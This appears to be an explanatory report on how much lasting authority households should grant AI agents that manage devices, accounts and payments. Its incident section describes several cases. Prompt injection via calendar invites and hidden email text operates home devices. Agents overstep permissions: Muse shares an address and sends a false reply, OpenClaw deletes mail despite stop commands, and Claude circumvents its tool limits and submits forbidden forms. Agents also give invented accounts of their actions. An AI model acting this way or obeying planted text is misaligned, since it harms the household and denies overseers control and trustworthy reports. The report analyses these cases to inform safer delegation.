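# How much standing authority households should give AI agents that manage their devices, accounts and payments

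## What does it mean to give a home agent standing authority?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using software tools. A household agent does tasks for people at home, such as reading their mail, comparing prices, booking appointments, paying for things and turning the heating down. To do these tasks, it needs access to their accounts and devices. A household can grant this access one job at a time, or it can give the agent standing authority, which is lasting permission, given in advance, to act without asking each time.

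Agents of this kind reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026, and the families who use them have had little time to decide what to allow. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, quotes Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, who likens using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list" and adds that the risk depends on which keys. The comparison holds up well, except that digital access can expire, can be limited to one narrow use, and can sometimes be used to grant further access.

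### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it supplies a list of tools (search the mailbox, open a web page, set the thermostat), and the model acts by writing a request, called a tool call, to use one of them. This process runs in a loop.

One job in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is catching an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looking for a better deal. To do this, the model writes a call to search the mailbox for the provider's bills. The surrounding software sends that call to the mail service with a credential, which the service checks before returning the messages. The software adds the messages to the model's input text. The model compares the last two amounts and writes its next call, perhaps to open a rival provider's price list. This loop continues until the job is finished or the software stops to ask the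 user something.

The agent's power in this loop comes from the credential that the software attaches to the model's requests. Without one, a tool call to the mail service has no effect. The agent's authority therefore depends mostly on which credentials the software may attach, and under what conditions.

The tidier sort of credential is an access token, a digital pass that lets software use an account without the password, within a scope (the actions and data the permission covers) and often for a limited time. The user presses "connect", signs in on the provider's own page, sees what the agent is requesting, and agrees. The provider then issues the token. The usual standard for this is OAuth, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that the apps companies connect to ChatGPT rely on it. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that what a connected app can access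 depends partly on which account the user connected and which provider permissions the user approved.

Many websites offer no such connection, so the agent opens the site in a browser and signs in with a stored login, as the user would. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes storage that lets Meta's agent use a password without seeing it. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's agents can sign in through ChatGPT's own password manager or through 1Password, a commercial one. Hiding the password from the model protects the password but does little to limit what the agent can do after signing in, because the website gives it the same access as the account holder, except on pages that require a second proof of identity. The website will also record the agent's actions as a family member's. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab have proposed a framework in which an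 agent's authority is authenticated and auditable, so that people can restrict what they delegate and still trace who did what.

The model in this loop receives its user's instructions and the emails and web pages it reads as the same kind of text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in an email, web page or other content, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it. For example, an email to the family might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement. If the agent complies, it does so with the household's own credentials. A family deciding what authority to grant therefore has to consider both the agent's competence and good behavior and the risk that anyone who can get a message in front of it might be able to use that authority.

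### What households can use now

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. It runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. SiliconANGLE reports that it needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps. It can also pay through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe that generates a one-time card for each purchase.

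OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as "always-on agents". The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. On December 2 the company extended Dots from its $100 plan to its $20 plan, and to Europe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. ChatGPT itself can connect to a user's iCloud mail and calendar and, in the United States, to bank accounts to give spending advice.

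Meta's newest figures for Muse come from its October 21 earnings call. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, and a quarter of them used it daily, most often for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Setting up an agent is easy and free, so the daily figure, roughly 2.5 million, is a better guide to how many people regularly use one. The analytics firm Sensor Tower similarly estimated 10.2 million US downloads in 40 days but seven-day retention of only 30% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*).

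The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after launch showing that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, and more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt. About a million people therefore used Muse in a given week without prompting it. The agent may have been acting for them under standing authority, or they may just have opened the app to look. Forlini's report gives no user count for Dots.

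Smart-home assistants have been in houses much longer. In July 2026, Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's voice assistant, gained more smart-home control, outside services and ways to pay (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa+ just got a major free update*). In Japan, an Amazon manager told a launch event in October that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in a year (full presentation in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). In the manager's examples, people told Alexa to turn on the air conditioning or turn off a light. A person requests each of those actions at the time, whereas standing authority begins when the assistant changes the temperature without being asked.

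A household's permission is also not always enough, because the service can refuse to deal with the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent. Axios reports in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

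### Scope, duration and discretion

A household can separately choose three settings that together determine how much authority the agent has.

Scope covers which actions the agent may take and which data it may use. Meta, for instance, lets a Muse user decide whether the agent can only read mail or can also send it. Duration is how long the permission lasts, whether for one task, for a month, or until somebody withdraws it. Discretion is whether the agent acts alone, acts and reports afterwards, or asks first.

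Suppose one adult lets an agent read and send email for a single afternoon to organize a birthday party, with a check before each message goes out. The other adult lets an agent read email indefinitely without asking, but never send it. The party agent could embarrass somebody. The reading agent will see every medical letter, school report and bank notice that arrives for years, including ones nobody had in mind when access was granted. There is no sensible way to compare the two grants on one scale, and a family that tries will probably focus on sending, because that is the part it can picture going wrong.

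The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, says that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. A program that prints documents, for example, needs access only to the printer and the document. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that monitors a household's affairs, because nobody can say beforehand which account the next useful action will involve. Product design can help a little. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can be as narrow as one task, one service, one transaction or one period of time. But these products are sold on their ability to find things to do that the user had not thought of, which encourages broad permissions with no end date.

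A permission with no end date lasts until someone withdraws, or revokes, it. Revoking it affects only what happens afterward. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen.

Users usually grant discretion through a setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps: always ask; read without asking but ask before making changes; take low-risk actions without asking; and take all supported actions without asking. The standard account-wide menu omits the last option. A user who chooses the low-risk setting also delegates the judgment of what counts as risky. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file, making a purchase and changing security settings.

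When the setting requires a person's approval, the software shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one particular action before it happens. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can sometimes also choose to allow all future low-risk actions on that account, or all supported ones, so the answer to a prompt about one email can give the agent standing authority over the mailbox. A middle option between approval prompts and full freedom is to let the agent act and report afterwards. Meta promises a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, which helps a family find a mistake and perhaps repair it. But the record can prevent a mistaken email only if somebody reads the plan before the email is sent.

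The software also controls what an agent can access separately from when it must ask. OpenAI's settings determine when ChatGPT asks for approval, but they do not change what the provider's token allows, and tightening them does not revoke access the user has already granted. An agent set to "always ask" may still hold a token that can delete the whole mailbox, and only the software that asks for approval prevents the agent from using it without permission. If that software has a flaw, or a thief gets the token, the only remaining limits are the token's scope and expiry date.

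### Using, administering and owning

Scope also includes the distinction between using, administering and owning a device or account, which may matter more than any other distinction for a home. Using it means operating it for its ordinary purpose. Administering it requires administrator rights, which allow changes to its settings, users and security. Owning it, here, means controlling the owner account, which can add or remove every other user, including the agent, and recover access if it is lost.

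The examples below assume a household of two adults and a teenager. The adults also help an elderly parent, who lives elsewhere, with bills and a phone. The household has a router, a smart lock on the front door, cameras, a thermostat, and several phones and laptops. It also has an email account, a password manager, a bank account and a card. The boundaries between levels vary by product, but an agent at each level could typically do the following.

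| | Use | Administration | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Go online through the home network | Change the Wi-Fi password, block a device, open the network to outside connections | Reset the router and shut the adults out of its settings |
| Door lock | Lock and unlock the door | Add or delete entry codes, turn off alerts | Remove every other user, move the lock to another account |
| Cameras | Watch live and recorded video | Stop recording, delete clips, share the feed | Remove the adults, register the cameras to someone else |
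| Thermostat | Raise or lower the temperature | Change schedules, limits and who may adjust them | Remove all other users |
| Phones and laptops | Open apps and files under one person's login | Install software, create users, loosen the teenager's controls | Lock or erase the device remotely, change the account behind it |
| Email | Read, search, send and delete messages | Set up forwarding, connect other apps | Change the password and recovery phone number |
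| Password manager | Fill in a login on a website | Share, change or export stored logins | Remove family members, delete the vault |
| Bank account | See transactions, pay existing payees | Add payees, raise limits, redirect alerts | Replace the login and contact details, close the account |
| Card | Pay | Change limits, add the card to another phone | Order a replacement, close the card |

From left to right, the columns show actions that are harder to put right, not necessarily more harmful. Unlocking the front door at three in the morning counts only as use, and so does paying a swindler who is already on the payee list. A family can turn down a thermostat or relock a door. But if the agent has added an entry code, that code keeps working after the agent loses its own access, and someone has to know to look for it. If the agent holds the owner account, the family may have no account left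 that can remove the agent.

Most of the tasks the companies advertise are in the left-hand column. OpenAI's examples for Dots include watching for apartments and, once the user approves, starting a refund request for a television that has dropped in price. It also tests its models on tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. None of these tasks requires the power to add users.

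Access to one row can give an agent access to others. Many services let a person who has forgotten a password reset it through an emailed link. An agent that can read the inbox and open a browser could request a reset for the door lock's account, follow the link and gain the owner's control of the lock, even though the family connected the agent only to the mail and the thermostat. A password manager is a more direct route, since it may hold the owner's login for every other row. A second proof of identity on a device the agent cannot reach, such as a code that appears only on one adult's phone, blocks the email route for services that require it. A code sent by email does not, because the agent can read it.

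## What does a household gain when the agent need not ask?

A limit on an agent's authority is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the help the household loses. That help is easiest to see in security work, because most households don't do it. For instance, when someone finds a flaw in a router's firmware, its built-in software, the maker may publish a patch to correct it, but the patch protects the router only once it is installed.

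### How long home devices go unpatched

In a 2025 survey of 3,242 UK internet users, 84% said they had never updated their router and 81% still had the administrator password it came with (Stahie, *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?*, 2025). The comparison site Broadband Genie commissioned the survey with help from McAfee (ISPreview, *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack*, 2025). McAfee sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming numbers, but the answers have been similar for years. The figure was 89% in the previous year's survey (ISPreview, *Survey Claims UK Internet Users Leave Broadband Routers Open to Hackers*, 2024) and 86% in a 2018 survey of 2,205 people (Tom's Guide, *The One Router Setting Everyone Should Change (But No One Does)*).

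Someone who has never updated a router may own one that updates itself. SlashGear's *Do You Need To Replace A Router That No Longer Gets Updates?* cites an estimate that 71% of households with home internet use their provider's router, and providers can install firmware remotely. It is less clear whether they do so promptly. For *Watching the Weak Link into Your Home* (2020), researchers monitored the remote-management traffic of ten Western European households for twelve months. Makers released updates for three of the router models, but the researchers saw no provider install any of them. Two owners installed the updates by hand, after four and twenty days, and a third router was still unpatched after ten months, when the study ended. Ten homes recruited through one researcher's contacts can't establish how providers behave in general, but they suggest that unnoticed automatic updates don't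 fully explain the survey results.

Device makers cause some of the delay, and no household setting can fix that, because owners who install every update on the day it comes out can still be exposed. *AutoFirm* (2024) looked for known flaws in the ready-made software that makers build into smart devices. Four in five of the flaws it found had been known for at least four years when the maker released the firmware. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran 54 published attack programs against firmware from 566 models of router and camera. They found 181 models still vulnerable on their newest firmware to flaws that the makers had not disclosed for those models, and an internet scan found more than 1.04 million such devices in use.

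Old routers are a related problem because they often stay in use for six to ten years and nothing on the device shows that support has ended, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*. Sometimes the only remedy is to replace the router. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker within radio range take over some home routers without the Wi-Fi password. No patch or known setting blocks the attack, and the older chips will probably never get a fix.

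### What automatic updating changes

No good before-and-after measurements of automatic updating in homes seem to exist. The best evidence for its benefits is indirect and comes from what people do when a device prompts them.

Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, showed 392 people a screenshot of a router offering a firmware update during setup. Among respondents who did not update their routers or did not know about updates, 41% of those answering in Chinese and 23% of those answering in English said they would press "Cancel". Even among those who said they always update when notified, 32% and 22% respectively said they would cancel or close the page. The respondents were friends and acquaintances of the researchers and of earlier respondents, only 71 of them answered in English, and they were responding to a screenshot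 rather than a real router. Still, it looks like some routers miss updates because people dismiss the prompt. Ye and colleagues recommend that routers update automatically unless the owner opts out, for instance because an update might break something.

This is evidence for letting software act without asking, but not yet for letting an AI agent do so, because the software here is the maker's own updater.

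### Has AI shortened the time a household has to patch?

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to work out what the flaw was. They can then write an exploit to attack anyone who has not updated. Few people used to have the skill to do this. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argued that AI would make it very quick, and events in 2026 have largely confirmed this.

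Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and Google's researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that makers had already patched. After an AI agent discovered a flaw in a business remote-access product, one group was exploiting it within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more were doing so within a week.

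*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the venture-capital firm a16z, describes another case. On August 31, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers through two flaws made public four days earlier. The campaign broke into 395 organizations, half of them schools. Exploits have also become cheap. OpenAI produced 948 of them for the Linux operating system in 30 hours for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). These exploits give full control to somebody who already has some access to the machine, so they would not get a stranger into a home network on their own.

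All the victims in these cases were organizations, and there is no comparable measurement for homes. But home equipment has flaws too. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, lists the router firmware company Totolink among the largest sources of this year's disclosures. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so most missed patches will never matter, but a family can't tell which ones will.

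The time between a patch's release and the first attacks has probably shortened, but the change matters most to conscientious owners. Someone who installed a router patch after twenty days was reasonably prompt in 2019, but would now be more than two weeks too late for an attack that begins on day four. Attackers have always had enough time to reach the large majority of owners, who never update. In some cases no updater is fast enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents used a rough idea of the flaw to find an exploit before the public patch existed.

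### Which jobs need standing authority

Standing authority is useful when nobody can predict when the agent will have to act, and when waiting for a person does more harm than an occasional wrong action. Suppose a sensor reports a water leak. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *D* the damage done while the agent waits for an answer, and *W* the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*.

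Some invented figures show how this works. If one leak alarm in ten is real, an hour's delay in a real leak does $2,000 of damage, and closing the valve needlessly causes $20 of inconvenience, then the average loss per alarm is $200 from waiting an hour and $18 from closing the valve at once. The agent should close it. In a second case, a coat is on sale for $300, which is $30 off, and the sale will end before the family can approve the purchase. There is a 90% chance that they still want the coat. Buying it without asking saves $27 on average, but if the shop refuses returns, it also wastes $30 on average, so the agent should ask. If returning the coat takes only $20 of trouble, the average loss falls to $2 and the agent should buy. Whether the agent should ask can therefore depend on the shop's returns policy rather than the agent's ability.

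*D* also depends on whether an adult is available to answer. At noon, one may reply in a minute, and asking does almost no harm beyond the interruption. At three in the morning, or during a long flight, the same question might go unanswered for hours.

| Job | Authority that has to last | What could do it without an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Install a router update overnight | Administrator rights on the router | The maker's automatic update |
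| Shut off the water after a leak alarm | Permission to close one valve | A leak sensor linked to the valve |
| Respond to an intruder alert | Control of lights, recording and phone alerts | The alarm system's own rules |
| Watch for a lower price | None for a public web page; payment only if the agent may buy | A price-alert service |
| Replace a password after a breach | Use of that login, and often of the mailbox | A warning from the password manager, then a person |
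| Replace reused passwords | None after the job is done | A person with a free evening |
| Find forgotten accounts | None after one search of the mailbox | A slow search by hand |
| Check whether the router still gets updates | None | The maker's support page |

Several of the most neglected jobs are in the lower half of the table. Reused passwords are dangerous because a thief who steals one from a shop can try it at the bank. But an adult can ask the agent to help replace them in one sitting, then withdraw its access. Forgotten accounts build up slowly, so a yearly search is enough.

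Watching and acting also need different permissions. A family can let an agent track a price for months and send a message when it falls, without giving the agent the power to pay. Products, however, tend to present monitoring and buying as one service.

### What people say they would delegate

Surveys on this question come mostly from businesses with a stake in the answer. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, draws on data from PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a trade publisher that sells advertising and partnerships to payments companies, which stand to earn money when agents shop. Webster still reaches a cautious conclusion, that consumers give up control "one key at a time" and that experience with AI and pressure in their lives predict who is ready to do so first.

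People's behavior may be a better guide than their survey answers. Shopping is popular among Muse's users, which shows real demand, though more for convenience than for security work. It does not show how many of them let the agent buy without approval.

Nobody seems to have published independent measurements of how many hours a home agent saves or how often it correctly completes chores like those in the table. Saving ten minutes on a grocery order is no gain if somebody spends fifteen checking it, and approval prompts take time too. For now, the case for convenience rests on users' impressions and companies' examples. The case for security is better documented, at least in showing that households need help.

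### What an agent adds to an automatic update

However, a household can get much of this benefit without a general agent. A maker's updater can install a patch at night without access to anybody's email or bank account. It typically accepts firmware only from the maker, and it doesn't take instructions from web pages. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to "update by default", enabling automatic updates and replacing equipment that can no longer receive them, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. This advice suits homes equally well.

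But each updater covers only one maker's products, and it can do nothing once the maker stops issuing patches. An agent could keep a list of every device in the house, check each one against its maker's support page and say when something needs replacing. Support can also end for reasons unrelated to the device. EPIC's *I Review Routers for a Living. Don’t Buy a Router Right Now* (2026) includes a warning from March that a US order restricting routers could leave some buyers without security fixes a year later. An agent can also explain settings. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 30% of Chinese-language and 44% of English-language respondents without a technical background said they did not understand the jargon and tended to accept whatever the device proposed.

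None of that help requires administrator rights. An agent needs them only to change the settings itself, and on a router they give it a lot of power. Ye and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls a router can redirect the family to fraudulent websites or expose devices inside the home to the internet. An agent with lasting control of the router could do the same by mistake, or because of a prompt injection in an email it read during an unrelated task.

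The agent is also software with flaws of its own. Markovic reports that Google counted more than 1,500 newly disclosed flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, and half of that year's flaws were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents. Those frameworks are mostly developers' tools, and the count is not evidence that Muse or Dots is unsafe. But a household that installs an agent to reduce its security work also adds software that needs patching.

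For updates, a single supervised session is probably a better tradeoff than lasting administrator rights. In that session, the agent can find every device, help an adult turn on automatic updates where the maker offers them, and list the devices without that option. Lasting rights would then help only with the listed devices, and some of those will have no patch to install.

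## How have agents misused the authority they were given?

By the end of 2026, journalists and AI companies had described many cases in which an agent misused its access. Some involved overreach, where the agent went beyond what the user asked for, whether or not its permissions allowed it. In others, an outsider got the agent to act against the people it was supposed to serve. Sorting these cases by cause is more useful than sorting them by damage, because a fix for one cause often does nothing for another. For example, a clearer permission screen does not help a user whose agent has lost its instructions.

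### A permission broader than its owner realized

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb gave the agent his building's address as the pickup location and asked it to handle inquiries. He chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply to buyers without a new prompt each time.

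Muse accepted a low offer, gave a buyer the address and agreed to a pickup while Robb was out. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account falsely told him that Robb was there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes these times from Robb's screenshot of a message Muse sent him late that night. An agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and also reported a wait of about 20 minutes.

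Robb and Meta disagreed less than it first seemed. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, initially replied that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already at the building. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots could not show, at that stage, whether Muse had exceeded a permission or used one that Robb had already given.

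Robb then went through the activity with Meta and said he learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said that Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". Both accounts can be true. Robb thought that answering inquiries was different from inviting a stranger to his building, but Muse needed only one permission because it does both by message. Meta has separate checks for some steps, including sending email and making purchases. TechCentral reports that a second agent monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it seek authorization. Neither safeguard seems to have caught this sale, probably because Muse already had permission to reply.

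The false reply is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about permissions, because permission to answer buyers doesn't include telling them things that are untrue. A clearer prompt would not have corrected the message.

Sataua reports that Robb and the buyer eventually made amends. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him, and he says that Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. But the buyer has already learned the address, and nobody can undo that. According to Constantin, Muse used Robb's account to apologize to the buyer and suggest another date, so even its attempt at repair relied on the same kind of access.

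Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she had not granted it access to other apps. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal's encryption does not prevent this, because the phone must decrypt a message before showing it in a notification.

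*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reuters repeated the test with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organization. Muse read the messages through notifications on an Android phone and through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone. A couple with different phones might therefore give the same agent different access without choosing to.

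### An instruction the agent lost

Summer Yue, who directs research on "superintelligence alignment and safety" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), was better placed than most people to use an agent carefully. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own Mac mini. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test mailbox, she connected it to her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

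The agent began deleting email anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. It kept running commands, including one labeled a "nuclear option" that would put nearly everything older than February 15 in the trash. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a few weeks, so she could probably have recovered most of them.

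Yue blamed a step called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a job grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Her real mailbox was large enough to trigger this step, which dropped the instruction to wait.

The instruction to wait was only text in the model's input, and the agent had been able to delete mail from the start. A permission checker is software outside the model that allows an action, blocks it or refers it to a person. One could have kept blocking deletions after the model lost the instruction. Yue's stop messages had the same weakness because they were also text for the model to act on. She regained control only at the computer running the agent. Muse and Dots run in their companies' clouds, so a family can't stop them at a computer at home and depends on whatever stop control the company provides.

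The weeks of good results were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because this failure depended on the size of the mailbox and could not have appeared in the small one. Trying an agent on something small is still sensible, but a family that tests one on a nearly empty email account could miss the same kind of failure.

### Instructions planted by an outsider

A prompt injection attack can succeed even when the user has made no mistake and the agent remembers every instruction. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, describes the best-known household example, a demonstration against Google's Gemini assistant, which had access to a user's calendar and could control smart-home devices. The researchers sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions planted in it. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and followed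 the instructions. In the demonstrations, it turned off lights, opened window shutters and switched on a boiler.

The researchers attacked their own test setup, so there was no victim and someone was watching for the result. They warned Google months before they published, and Google added defenses. In an ordinary home, somebody in the room would notice the lights going out, but a boiler could run for days in an empty house. All three actions are easy to reverse, but closing the shutters would not undo a burglary that happened while they were open.

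Many people would let an assistant read their calendar or control their lights, and neither permission looks excessive on its own. Combining them is dangerous because strangers can add text to a calendar, and the assistant may treat that text as instructions to operate the lights. Inboxes, shared documents and product review pages can also contain text from strangers.

How often such attacks work depends heavily on the test. In results Anthropic published for its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, a single attempt using strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan succeeded about one time in 20. When the attacker could make ten attempts, at least one succeeded about a third of the time. Anthropic also tested the model as a browser agent with added safeguards. The attack success rate in that test was about 1%, which the company said was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic has since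 released newer models, so these figures are more useful for understanding how the measurements work than for judging the agents people use now.

Each figure measures only how likely the agent is to follow an attack from the test set that reaches it. It doesn't measure how many such attacks a family will receive, or what the agent could do for the attacker. Suppose a hostile email has a 1% chance of working and a household receives 100 of them. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of the same email tend to succeed or fail together. That lowers one household's risk from a repeated attack, but it also means that an email that works against one family's agent may work against thousands of others using the same product.

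### Control over somebody else's account

Koebler (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, reported on June 1 that hackers said they had taken over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support chatbot. They asked it to change the email address associated with an account, and it did. They did not need to hide their request, because the chatbot was meant to take requests from the public. The claims coincided with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force.

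Whoever controls that address can usually reset the password, so Meta had in effect given the chatbot one of an owner's powers over other people's accounts. Attackers often have to steal an administrator's credentials to get that kind of power, but in this case they only had to ask the chatbot. Computer-security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

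Meta's support chatbot assisted with an account takeover, even though Meta had announced the support system in March as a way to make accounts safer. Meta had said, for example, that AI could spot a takeover by combining signs that look harmless individually, such as a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

By the time Koebler's report appeared, hackers were saying on Telegram that the method no longer worked, and Meta seemed to have fixed the flaw within the previous day. After publication, Meta confirmed the fix and said it was securing the affected accounts. The owners could do little to reverse the change themselves, since password-reset messages would now go to the attacker. Takeovers of famous accounts are noticed quickly, but an elderly parent who rarely opens Instagram might not notice one for months.

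The account holders had not given the chatbot any authority, so no setting on a home agent would have protected them. But a home agent could fail in the same way. If it has administrator rights over the front-door lock and also answers the family's messages, somebody claiming to be Grandma on a new phone could ask it for an entry code, and the agent would have to decide from a text message whether that person belongs to the household.

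### A restriction the agent worked around

Agents sometimes get around barriers even when nobody has attacked them or told them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

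Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. It withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders have little information to check that assessment against.

A household example appeared just before Muse's launch. In an internal post that Reuters reviewed, a Meta employee described an agent asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. According to TechCentral, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed the user's private iCloud photos. Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident, so the post is the only evidence for it.

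A model trained to complete tasks learns to get past obstacles such as broken links and missing pages, and it may not reliably distinguish these from barriers that somebody put there on purpose. The link-shortening case matters most for a home, because Claude got around a limit on its own tools. A shortened link is a different address that leads to the same page, so a rule that checks only the address may miss it. If an agent's credential doesn't cover the photo library, that limit is much harder for the agent to get around.

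*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. A household that did the same would give up most of what it wanted the agent for.

### Why nobody can turn the cases into a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, and often why, but it can't be used to estimate how frequently an agent will misbehave in everyday use. When the failure is as serious as losing control of an account, one case may still be enough for a family to refuse a permission.

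Reuters based its November report on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. By then, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. These numbers can't show how often problems occur, because the posts came only from employees, while the downloads include everyone else. Meta called the cases isolated incidents, but outsiders can't easily check that claim either.

Some reported incidents may not have happened as they appeared to. One employee's Muse added two bank balances to a chat about fishing weather, and he feared they were another customer's. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was exposing other people's data or inventing it. A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts pushed the agent to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to make up messages in response. Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb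 stay without permission, a claim that is easier to check because a booking leaves a receipt.

An agent can make matters worse by giving a false explanation of what it did. In September, Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., said Muse had read his private messages without permission, but Meta disputed this. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, wrote test code to try the same thing on a Mac and found that the operating system blocked it unless the user had granted full disk access. Reece therefore thinks Meta is probably right about the permission, but says Muse clearly invented its first explanation of how it saw the messages. Families need records from the software that carried out the actions, because the agent's own account may be false.

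Incident databases have the same problems. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes the entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary of Yue's case is AI-generated. Her post spread widely because of her job. If an accountant had lost the same 200 emails, the case might never have reached a database. Quiet overreach, such as an agent reading a medical letter it didn't need, is even less likely to be recorded, because the family may never find out.

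Measuring how often agents overreach requires knowing what each user asked for and recording everything the agent did, including the actions nobody complained about. Researchers have measured overreach in an experiment with 113 people. The companies that run these agents have records from far more users, but they do not appear to have published a comparable figure.

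## What do break-ins at password managers and device-management systems show?

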